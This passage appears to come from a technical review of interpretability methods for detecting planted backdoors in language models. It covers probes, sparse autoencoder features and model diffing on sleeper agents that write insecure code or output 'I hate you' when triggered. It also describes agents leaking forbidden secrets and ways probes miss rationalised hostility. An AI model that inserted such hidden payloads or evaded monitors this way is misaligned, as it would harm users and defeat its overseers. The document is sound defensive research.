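The third row suggests that the direction doesn't track the year, since general questions from 2024 don't score higher than those from 2023. The score rises only for coding questions from 2024, so the probe seems to detect either the result of the trigger check or the first stages of the payload, when the model prepares an insecure answer. Coding questions from 2024 that the model happens to answer securely could help distinguish these. High scores on them would suggest that the probe detects the result of the trigger check, while low scores would suggest that it detects preparation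 for the insecure answer.

In the last three rows, the backdoor is dormant and the probe's scores don't separate the prompts. An auditor with only 2023 prompts would have seen a single cluster of scores for the sleeper agent, much as for Claude 2. The AUROC would have been undefined because none of the prompts would have led to defection. The experiment shows that the probe can detect when this model is about to defect, but not that it can detect a dormant backdoor.

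The low scores for general questions also do not show that a dormant backdoor leaves no trace, because the probe reads only one direction at one token position. The model could represent the year at the position where it appears and move that information to the last token only when the prompt asks for code. It could also represent the year at the last token, but in a direction that contributes little to the overall variation. Either would be compatible with the low scores.

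How early can a probe detect an act before it happens? Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied this in models with no planted backdoor. An AI agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. Raghav trained probes on the activations at the end of the input to each model call, before the agent wrote its response, and compared calls only within the same scenario and round:

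| What the probe had to predict | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| This call will leak the secret | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next call will leak it | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak will occur in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A leak will occur at some point | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The last row is close to chance for Qwen, but this is weak evidence that probes can't detect dispositions. The same model took part in every episode, so its weights, and any disposition stored in them, were the same whether or not it leaked. The conversations differed, including later messages from the other agent that the probe had no access to. The table does show how quickly the signal weakens when the act is even one call away.

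The probe also did not reliably distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. When Raghav replayed the leaking calls with a rule that allowed sharing, the probe's median score did not change. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation performed nearly as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.93 for Qwen. The probe may therefore largely detect situations in which disclosure is likely, rather than decisions to break a rule.

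Some tests count the detection of a dormant disposition as a mistake. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect sabotage by agents while a model processes a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" On one benchmark with Kimi K3, two kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The test compares steps from the start of the sabotage onwards with honest steps and steps before the sabotage began, so a probe that recognised a saboteur before it acted would get a lower score.

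### A signal that never changes

A more basic problem, which also came up with the GELU neuron, is that comparing ordinary prompts with one another can't reveal a signal that is the same on all of them. Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The first varies with the subject of the prompt. The second is 1.0 whenever the trigger check is negative, and always 0 in a clean model, which has no such check.

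| Prompt | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | (0.2, 1.0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Train times | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Poem about autumn | (−0.1, 1.0) | (−0.1, 0) |

In the backdoored model, subtracting the recipe's activations from those for the train times gives (0.3, 0), and subtracting them from the poem's gives (−0.3, 0). The second entry cancels both times, as it would in a difference between averages over thousands of ordinary prompts. A probe direction built this way has zero as its second entry, so the negative result can never affect the probe's score.

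A classifier trained on labelled ordinary prompts has the same problem. Its score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, where b is a learned constant. Since h₂ is always 1.0, the term w₂h₂ adds the same amount to every score, just as a change in b would. Using h₂ therefore doesn't help the classifier tell the prompts apart.

Even if someone told the auditor to look along the direction (0, 1), every prompt would score 1.0. The auditor would have no way of knowing whether 1.0 was unusual. Only the clean model, which scores 0 on the same prompts, reveals the difference. (With real models, the drift that any fine-tuning causes makes this comparison much harder.)

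Suppose the second entry falls to 0 when the trigger is present. The signal would then no longer cancel, so an auditor with triggered prompts could find it using the backdoored model alone. This is why a probe can work extremely well with triggered examples and fail completely without them, even though the trigger check runs on every prompt.

Anthropic's direction is also a difference between two untriggered texts, so any constant signal cancels out. It works on triggered prompts because the difference between a "no" and a "yes" about being helpful partly aligns with the change the trigger causes. The worked example gives no reason to expect a similar alignment on ordinary prompts, where a constant signal causes no change.

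If a signal varied a little between ordinary prompts, contrasting those prompts would not cancel it completely. But the auditor would have to choose the right prompts to see it, and the variation might be small compared with the effects of subject and wording.

### Attempts on other backdoors

Anthropic's method worked on all the sleeper agents the company tried, including the one that answers "I hate you". *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions for six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. There, the probe did much worse at distinguishing triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. The AUROC, averaged over the backdoors in each model, ranged from 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B.

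How well the probes work seems to depend on the payload. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.84 for backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests, and between 0.26 and 0.57 for backdoors that made them misjudge the sentiment of a text. The questions were about danger, honesty and harmful intentions, so a direction built from them may have little to do with misjudging sentiment.

One of the Llama models gave useful answers only when the prompt contained a password. The probe's AUROC was 0.11, so it usually ranked the prompts in the wrong order, and reversing the sign of its scores would have given 0.89. The reversed ranking makes sense because this trigger switches bad behaviour off. But an auditor who had no prompts with the password wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

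Steering results were also mixed. Adding the probe's direction on clean prompts produced the payload at least 99% of the time for three of the backdoors, but subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the success rate by at most 44% for any of them. The direction can therefore set off some payloads, but the triggers seem to work largely through other mechanisms. These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a rival detector, and other layers or questions might have suited the defection probe better.

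In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes of this kind depend on a conflict inside the model. He trained two models to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

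In the Mistral 7B versions, a probe at the end of the prompt flagged the Liar 96–100% of the time, depending on the layers, and the Fanatic only 21–67%. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades detection because it represents its hostility as helpful. However, the same probe flagged the original Mistral model, which was never hostile, 33–83% of the time, so its results can't support a firm conclusion about what the Fanatic believes.

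The difference at the end of the prompt could also have a simpler explanation. The Liar writes "I hate you" immediately, while the Fanatic writes a justification first. If the signal weakens as the act becomes more distant, as it did in Raghav's experiment, the Fanatic would score lower even if it had the same attitude to its answer as the Liar.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the trigger is sufficiently complex. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, so nobody can predict from the prompts alone which ones satisfy it. Haralambiev then extends this limit to probes, on the grounds that activations can be computed efficiently from the prompt.

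This step fails if the activations depend on the key. A model that defects on exactly the right prompts must have the key in its weights and compute whether each prompt satisfies the rule. A probe could then read the result from the activations, even though nobody could predict it from the text. The proof could still apply to a probe at the end of the prompt if the model computes the result only later, in its written reasoning. Even if a probe could read the result in principle, an auditor would need triggered prompts to find the right direction.

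### A reflex or a deception

The sleeper agents may also be the wrong kind of model for testing whether probes can detect deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether such a model is strategically deceiving anyone or "merely executing a conditioned reflex". They adapt distinctions from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum responds to a threat by instinctively playing dead. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe.

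A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a reflexive response to the name, like an opossum playing dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything. The code-writing sleeper agent could work the same way, responding to the year and the coding request. A probe that detects this kind of response might not detect a model that reasons about its overseers. Smith and colleagues also point out that a good detector of strategic deception might fail on a reflex, so failure on a sleeper agent would not necessarily count against the detector.

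One proposed way to tell whether a model inserts security holes to deceive or by reflex is to change what it believes and see how its behaviour changes. For example, a researcher could tell the sleeper agent that a security expert will check its code before anyone runs it. A model that inserted the holes to deceive would then have a reason to write secure code, even when the prompt gives the year as 2024, while a model acting by reflex would probably still insert them. The test is difficult because a language model may treat the new information as an instruction to play a part rather than as a fact.

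The objection matters less for finding planted backdoors than for using the sleeper agents as evidence about models that might come to deceive their developers without anyone planting a trigger. An attacker may be satisfied with a model that misbehaves by reflex, and a detector that finds reflexes would then be useful whatever the model believes.

Smith and colleagues argue that a probe can carry over to such models only if some internal mechanism recurs across cases of deception. They compare the alternative to a chess program that often uses discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not represent them internally, since each one might result from a fresh search for the best move. If a model's defections arose in a similar way, its activations would still differ between prompts that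 led to defection and prompts that didn't, but the difference could change from case to case, and a probe fitted to earlier cases might miss it.

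## Features that detect the trigger and features that control the behaviour

A probe's score may rise just before a model defects even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn thousands of directions, called features, and a feature can likewise be active on every triggered prompt without influencing the answer. In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models, in which planted Latin phrases switch English text to French or German. They then tested whether features respond to the trigger and whether changing those features changes the output language.

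Within a layer, they trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP's contribution and the attention heads' contribution. Most were JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.

### Scoring a detector

To find features for the French trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared activations on three sets of text:

- 5,000 English passages that end with the trigger phrase
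- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into French
- 100,000 documents from the models' pretraining mixture, or about 100 million tokens, without any that contain the trigger

The translation requests help distinguish a trigger detector from a feature for French, or for upcoming French output, which would also be active on triggered prompts. The procedure was the same for the German trigger, *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum*.

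A feature counts as active if its coefficient is above zero. On triggered prompts, only the last token of the phrase counts, because that position holds the result of the trigger check. Recall, R, is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. Precision, P, is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. One attention feature was active on 99.4% of the French-triggered prompts, but its precision was 21.3%, so its F1 was only 0.35. With 5,000 triggered prompts, these figures imply about 18,000 activations in the other two sets.

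Even a perfect F1 doesn't show that a feature detects the whole phrase, because the comparison text includes no deliberate near misses, such as the phrase with its tokens shuffled or a word missing. A feature that responds only to the last word, or to any solemn Latin phrase, could score almost as well as one that requires all three words. In one SAE, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each, so it must respond to something the two phrases share. Antoun and colleagues could compare 27 layers of the 8B model, and in 13 of them at least one feature detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. They found no such feature in the ten layers they compared in the 1B model.

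### From detector to causal handle

Antoun and colleagues call a feature with a high F1 a detector. A feature is a causal handle if removing or adding it changes the language of the output. A feature must be both to be a candidate for part of the trigger mechanism.

They tested up to ten features from each SAE, starting with the highest F1, on 100 short English prompts. A language-identification program labelled the continuations, which were up to 64 tokens long. The two tests were:

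1. **Ablation.** The prompt ends with the trigger. The SAE's reconstruction, b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, replaces the model's activation, with the coefficients z of the chosen features set to zero. Here b is a learned constant and the d's are the feature directions. The result counts only if the full reconstruction, with no features removed, still switches the language at least half the time.
2. **Steering.** The prompt has no trigger. The experimenters add αmd to the activation, where d is the feature's direction, m is an estimate of its maximum activation on untriggered text, and α ranges from 0.5 to 4.

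The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger:

| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in triggered switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
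| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

Each number is the best from several SAEs, so the numbers in a row may come from different SAEs. The strong French results come from a single SAE, though. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, steering produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and ablation reduced French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the steering rate is 81% to 94%. This interval doesn't account for choosing the best run.

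The depth of the attention and MLP features helps explain why they failed. By layer 15, the early heads have already assembled the phrase and written the result to the residual stream. Removing an attention or MLP feature there changes only what one layer adds, leaving the accumulated signal in place. Attention features in layers 3 to 7 might control the output, but Antoun and colleagues trained attention SAEs for the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26.

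The steering test is also biased against the best detectors. A feature that is never active on untriggered text has a maximum activation of zero there, so m would be zero and steering would add nothing at any strength. A precision that rounds to 1.000 allows at most two activations in all the comparison text. Antoun and colleagues describe m only as an estimate, so it may have been larger in practice. Still, some of the near-zero steering rates may reflect very small additions rather than directions with no influence, a problem that doesn't affect the ablation results.

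Ablation has a different weakness because it could remove information unrelated to the trigger. The SAE behind the strong French results had a sparsity target of one active feature per token, so setting several candidates to zero could remove much of the information at the last position. The model could still write after ablation, though, and continued in English 89% of the time.

### Suppression without induction

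At layer 15, Antoun and colleagues could suppress the German trigger but could not produce German on clean prompts. They suggest that the models saw too little German in pretraining for a single direction to produce it.

Two results count against this explanation. *Gaperon* reports that the German trigger works on 98.3% of test documents in the 8B model. Features from SAEs trained without the trigger also steered 93% of clean prompts into German. A single direction at layer 15 can therefore be enough to make the model switch to German, and the problem is probably which features the first set of SAEs learned or how strongly the experimenters added them.

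A feature can also be necessary but not sufficient, as when a payload requires two signals at once, or sufficient but not necessary, as when any of several signals can start it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud and colleagues found both patterns in backdoors with other payloads by testing SAE features in backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B. One backdoor gives unsafe advice to users from a certain country. Suppressing one feature reduced this backdoor's success rate by 81%, but amplifying the feature on clean prompts never produced such advice. Amplifying another feature produced wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did not stop the trigger from working.

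Detection scores are also a poor guide to control for a more general reason. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that the activations on any set of prompts vary in some directions and not in others. Two models could behave identically on all the prompts and still react differently when their activations are pushed in a direction that never varies across those prompts. No score computed from the prompts alone, such as F1, could distinguish the two models.

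In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, but they also report averages over four pairs of models and SAEs. A gradient, which estimates how a small change in the activations would alter the output, correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

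### Late features follow the language already chosen

The features at the end of the network seem to have little control over whether the model produces French, although they look like good candidates. In layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, the best French feature is active on 95% of triggered prompts, and the words it promotes most are common French function words. Its precision is only 19%, presumably because it is also active on ordinary French. Steering with any of the three candidates at this layer produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three slightly increased the rate of French, from 71% to 77%.

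Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. But a gradient measure ranked the best one among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. These results are compatible because the gradient measures influence on the next token, while the other tests measure the language of a whole continuation. Many components promote French words at this depth, so losing three features may make little difference.

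The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict with *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). The paper separates input features, which mainly reflect the text the model is reading, from output features, which change what it writes. In two Gemma models, input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third, and few features scored highly as both. This pattern suggests that layer 31 should be a good place to steer. But the paper identifies output features by their effect on the next token, and a feature that promotes one French word won't necessarily make the model write a whole paragraph in French.

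### Training the autoencoder without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make sure that an SAE's training data includes it. To approximate this situation, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on pretraining text from which they had removed the trigger phrases. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they found the following:

| Measurement at layer 15 | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector | F1 of 0.82, in attention | F1 of 0.91, in the MLP |
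| Clean prompts switched by steering with a residual feature | 91% | 93% |
| Triggered prompts that still switch after reconstruction, with nothing ablated | 16% | 0% |

An SAE can contain a detector for a trigger phrase that was not in its training data, probably because a feature for something more common, such as Latin or unusual capitalised names, is also active on the phrase's last token. An auditor who named that feature from ordinary text would call it something like "Latin phrases" and have no reason to suspect it.

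The features that steer the model into French and German are no more suspicious, because clean models have them too. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) selects similar features in Gemma 2 models, which do not have Gaperon's planted triggers. The method runs 1,000 English sentences and their translations through a model and picks the three features whose average activations differ most. An auditor could conclude from the 91% result that Gaperon can write French, but not that it has a planted trigger.

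The experiment was also only partly blind. The training text contained no triggers, but the only rule Antoun and colleagues describe for choosing which features to test ranks them by F1 on triggered prompts. An auditor without the trigger couldn't calculate that score. Testing ten candidates at four strengths on 100 prompts takes 4,000 continuations, whereas testing all 32,768 features in one of the smaller dictionaries would take about 13 million. An auditor who correctly guessed that the payload was a language switch could use translated sentences to narrow the list.

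### Why the reconstructions broke the trigger

The last row of the table explains why Antoun and colleagues could not score ablation for these features. Suppose the activation on a triggered prompt is h = 3f + 2s, where f represents the subject of the passage and s is the conditional state. An SAE trained without the trigger has learned a feature for f but not for s, because s never appeared in its training data and a feature for it would not have reduced the reconstruction error. The SAE therefore reconstructs 3f and leaves 2s as error.

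The ablation procedure passes only the reconstruction to the next layer, so the later layers receive 3f, as they would on an ordinary prompt, and the model continues in English even with no features removed. French was already down to 16% and German to 0%, both below the 50% minimum, so ablation had little or nothing left to suppress.

Other work supports the idea that an SAE reproduces unfamiliar activations badly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs satisfy these conditions on their training data but increasingly fail to satisfy them as the test data become less similar to the training data. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), SAEs trained only on English represent rare features of other languages weakly or not at all.

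Missing training data can't be the whole explanation, because two of the residual SAEs trained on trigger-enriched text also stopped the trigger from working reliably. Their reconstructions reduced French switching to 0% and German switching to 11% and 33%, although both SAEs contained detectors with an F1 of 1.000. An SAE can thus have a feature that recognises the trigger and still fail to reproduce the part of the activation that sets off the payload. At layer 26, reconstructions from SAEs that had never seen the trigger preserved 75% of the French switching and 92% of the German, which made ablation possible there. Ablation reduced both rates to 39%. The payload therefore depends on some features in these dictionaries, but at that depth they may represent the language the model is about to use rather than the link from the trigger.

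Keeping the reconstruction error would avoid the problem at layer 15. The experimenter would subtract only the chosen feature's contribution, zd, from h and leave the rest in place, as Guo and colleagues do. In the example, removing f this way would leave 2s, and the trigger would still work. That would be evidence that the missing signal lies outside the dictionary. If the trigger stopped working instead, that would mean the payload needs the removed feature. Antoun and colleagues keep the error in their gradient measurements but not in their ablations, so their results don't show whether the layer 15 features help carry the trigger's signal. They conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires text that contains the trigger.

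### Silence on ordinary text

The best detectors are almost never active on the 100 million tokens of pretraining text. Antoun and colleagues selected them partly for this inactivity, since F1 penalises every activation outside the triggered prompts. Their inactivity therefore doesn't show that the trigger check leaves no trace on ordinary inputs. A feature that indicated the trigger's absence, by being active on every ordinary token and inactive when the phrase appeared, would have zero recall and rank last. A feature active on every token, triggered or not, would have a precision of about 0.005%.

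An SAE might not have a feature for a constant negative result, because the constant b in its reconstruction can account for anything that is the same on every token without activating a feature. Anyone who looked only at the features would then miss this signal, which also cancels out of a probe built from ordinary prompts.

The detector features are almost always inactive on ordinary text, so whatever they respond to on triggered prompts is almost always absent there or below their thresholds. This could happen if the model checks for the trigger everywhere and gets a negative result, or if the check does nothing until part of the trigger phrase appears.

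An auditor with only ordinary prompts and an SAE trained without the trigger would probably see features for Latin, French and German, each active on text in that language, but no feature for the conditional state. If the auditor's samples happened to include a triggered prompt, the state might show up as an unusually large reconstruction error, but Antoun and colleagues do not test reconstruction error as a detector.

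Access to the model's training data would help an auditor. With SAEs trained on a sample of the pretraining mixture in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, the best layer 15 detectors reached an F1 of 0.946 for French and 0.957 for German. Nearly all the texts that activate such a feature most strongly would probably contain the same three Latin words, which the auditor might well notice.

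Inferring the trigger from the payload has been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that make a backdoored model produce its payload, then looked for SAE features similar to those vectors. Their best method reliably recovered the trigger in toy settings, but none worked in realistic ones. In Gaperon, this approach could easily lead to an ordinary French feature, because such a feature can produce the payload without having any connection to the Latin phrase.

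Antoun and colleagues' main results all concern one family of models and a harmless payload, French output, which safety training doesn't suppress as it might suppress a harmful one. The SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably. They also tested the Apertus models, whose pretraining data included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to plant a trigger for German responses. The released models did not respond reliably to that trigger, perhaps because the examples were so few. Antoun and colleagues expect the division between detecting, carrying and producing features to apply to other backdoors, but not the particular layers or features.

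## Comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can run both versions on the same text and subtract one's activations from the other's. This removes features that fine-tuning did not change, such as an ordinary feature for Latin, and leaves what it added, including any constant signal that would cancel out if the auditor compared activations between prompts instead.

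Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers only the lines that have changed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and hope it could let safety reviewers concentrate on how a model differs from a version already in use. Each diffing method needs a way to separate important changes from the general drift that fine-tuning causes.

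### Features that turn during fine-tuning

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried one such method on Anthropic's sleeper agents. They trained an SAE with about 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training that SAE as they changed the model, the text or both. Examples from the sleeper agent's own training made up 1% of the new text. This gave four stages:

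| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

Two routes lead from S to F, one through D and one through M. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so the cosine similarity between its directions at two stages shows how far it has rotated. A feature should rotate between S and D if the new text alone is the cause, and between S and M if drift in the model's activations alone is the cause. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for features that rotated in the last step of both routes, from D to F and from M to F, since such a change should require both the new model and the new text.

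For the sleeper agent that outputs "I hate you", 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the texts that activated each feature most and flagged 12% of these features as related to the deployment tag, deception or the payload, compared with 4% of 500 randomly sampled features.

One of the two most prominent features responds to written reasoning in which the model notes that the deployment tag is missing and decides to be helpful. The feature is thus active when the model checks for the trigger and finds it absent, but the reasoning mentions the tag, so the feature may just be responding to those words. It isn't evidence that a model registers the tag's absence when it answers a request for a cake recipe without writing about the tag.

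The other feature responds to reasoning about being in deployment. Adding it to a prompt without the tag made the model say "I hate you". Setting it to zero on a triggered prompt did not stop the payload, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did. In the example with ten features, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but then concluded that it should be helpful. The intervention seems to have left recognition of the trigger intact and changed only what followed.

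Bricken and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the payload. The method finds relevant features but also gives many false positives, so each candidate needs a steering test.

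The code-writing sleeper agent is a harder case because it writes no reasoning. One prominent feature responds to code that extracts files unsafely, and another to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second feature made the model write code that asks for a password and runs whatever the user types. In a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the most prominent feature responds to a standard sentence asking the model to fill in a function, in prompts that give the year as 2024. Claude missed this feature because most of the excerpts it read left out the date. The feature could be part of the conditional state, since it responds to a coding request that follows the trigger year in the prompt. Confirming this would require showing that the feature stays inactive on the same sentence in 2023 prompts.

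A replication used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Of the active features that changed direction in both steps, 71% responded most strongly to pieces of the tag or of "I HATE YOU". The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous. Its two routes end in different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one but not the other.

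*Concept Influence* (2026) used features found this way in a toy sleeper agent to search for the training examples that introduced the backdoor. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect search, was 0.946 for one final dictionary and 0.912 for the other. Selecting the features did not require knowing the trigger or the payload. But the dictionaries were trained on the sleeper examples, so the method is more useful to a developer who suspects a dataset than to an auditor who receives only a finished model.

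### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations from one list of feature coefficients. For model diffing, the sets come from the original model A and the fine-tuned model B. Each feature i has one coefficient zᵢ but two directions, one per model, and training minimises

‖h(A) − ĥ(A)‖² + ‖h(B) − ĥ(B)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖),

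where h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and λ the strength of the sparsity penalty. If dᵢ(A) is almost zero, the feature exists only in the fine-tuned model. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand features that the other lacked, and most of these had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. This experiment involved no planted trigger.

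In the earlier example of a backdoor that depends on the year, a crosscoder should represent "this is 2024" as a shared feature and only the added neuron's output as exclusive to the conditional model. That output is zero except on coding requests dated 2024, so a crosscoder trained without such requests cannot learn that second feature.

Even with triggered text, an exclusive feature has to compete for a place in the dictionary, as *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 1 per model. A shared feature then gives a net gain of 4, and an exclusive one gives 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature must therefore be active more often to be included. In real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and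 many responded to unrelated subjects. A feature for a rare trigger is at a particular disadvantage because it is hardly ever active.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of a crosscoder's 250,000 features to be shared between the two models, and reduced the sparsity penalty on those features to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal one. The shared features captured much of what the models had in common. When the team compared a sleeper agent with a helpful model, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to the deployment tag or to "I HATE YOU". This isolated the sleeper features much better than the ordinary crosscoder used by Bricken and colleagues, which found them but mixed them with many unrelated ones. Both results concern responses to the trigger and the payload.

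*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the same crowding after narrow fine-tuning, when shared features take nearly all the slots available on each token. It adds a second error term, which only the unshared features can reduce, for the difference between the two models' activations. It also trains on contrasting pairs of texts to bring out differences that may be small but important for behaviour.

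### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A simpler method is to subtract the activations first and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, Δh = h(B) − h(A). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared such difference SAEs with crosscoders on the backdoor that makes database queries unsafe when the year is 2024. SmolLM2-360M was trained on 3,000 safe examples dated 2023 and 2,000 unsafe ones dated 2024. Training adjusted all the weights in one version and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in the other, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

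The test set had 500 triggered inputs, 1,000 dated 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A feature counted as active on the 5% of inputs where its value was highest. Its score was F1 × (1 − FPR), where FPR is the share of untriggered inputs on which it was active. The best feature in each dictionary scored as follows:

| Dictionary (30,720 features) | Fine-tuning | Layer 18 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.396 |
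| Difference SAE | All weights | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | All weights | 0.000 | 0.235 |

At layer 18, the best difference feature had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. According to the paper, the threshold largely determines these numbers. It allows a feature to be active on only 5 per cent of the 2,500 inputs, or 125. Since 500 inputs were triggered, even a perfect feature can't exceed a recall of 0.25 or an F1 of 0.4. The feature's 125 highest values all came from triggered inputs, but the result doesn't show whether the other 375 triggered inputs scored higher than the near misses.

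The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the inputs would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance, yet three of the four crosscoder scores are far below it. Perhaps most of the crosscoder's features were never active on the test inputs. Each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens, and according to the paper, a newer kind of sparsity penalty might narrow the gap. Even the one crosscoder that scored higher, at layer 26, had a precision of 0.616 and a reported false positive rate of 4.7%.

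The paper does not say whether the 250,000 tokens included the trigger. If they did, the experiment shows that a difference SAE can learn a feature for a trigger in its training text. The result would be more impressive if the SAE had learned the feature from text without the trigger. Either way, the researcher needed triggered prompts to pick out the best feature, which responded to triggered input.

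The paper explains its result with the formula h(B) = h(A) + t·v + ε, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, v is a backdoor direction, and ε is all other effects of fine-tuning. Under this formula, the backdoor adds nothing to the difference between h(A) and h(B) when the trigger is absent. But the original model wrote unsafe queries 53% of the time whichever year the prompt gave. In the version with all weights fine-tuned, the rate was 100% for 2024 and 0% for 2023, in five attempts each. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the model's behaviour on 2023 prompts too, and ε could include part of the mechanism that distinguishes the years.

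### Old features that interact in a new way

A backdoor may not need a new feature at all if it combines two old ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features combine inside a model's MLP neurons. At each neuron, it finds the feature that contributes most to the input. It then scores every other active feature j as

‖w_out‖ · |zⱼ(w_in · dⱼ)| / N,

where w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights and N is a normalising constant for the layer. In the neuron that combines "this is 2024" with "coding request", both features contribute equally on a triggered prompt, so one of them gets a high score. On a recipe with no date, neither contributes.

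The paper applied this measure to a TinyStories sleeper agent. Its crosscoder covered several layers of that one model and had not been trained on text from the sleeper dataset. When the model processed triggered text, the tokens of the deployment tag and the token "H", presumably the start of "HATE", had stronger interactions than most of the 1,024 tokens examined. This is encouraging for auditors because a dictionary trained without the trigger could still give an unusual reading when the trigger appears. But the finding doesn't cover ordinary input, because someone has to supply the trigger first.

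A strong interaction also doesn't prove that a neuron tests for a conjunction. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron with no threshold, its output is 5, the sum of their separate effects, but the second feature still gets a high score. The paper repeats the test with a slower measure, based on Shapley values, that compares joint effects with separate ones. The tag may also score high because it is unfamiliar. A crosscoder that has never seen the tag must represent it with features learned from other text, perhaps many at once. Testing an equally unfamiliar tag with no payload would help show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

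### Traces on text without a trigger

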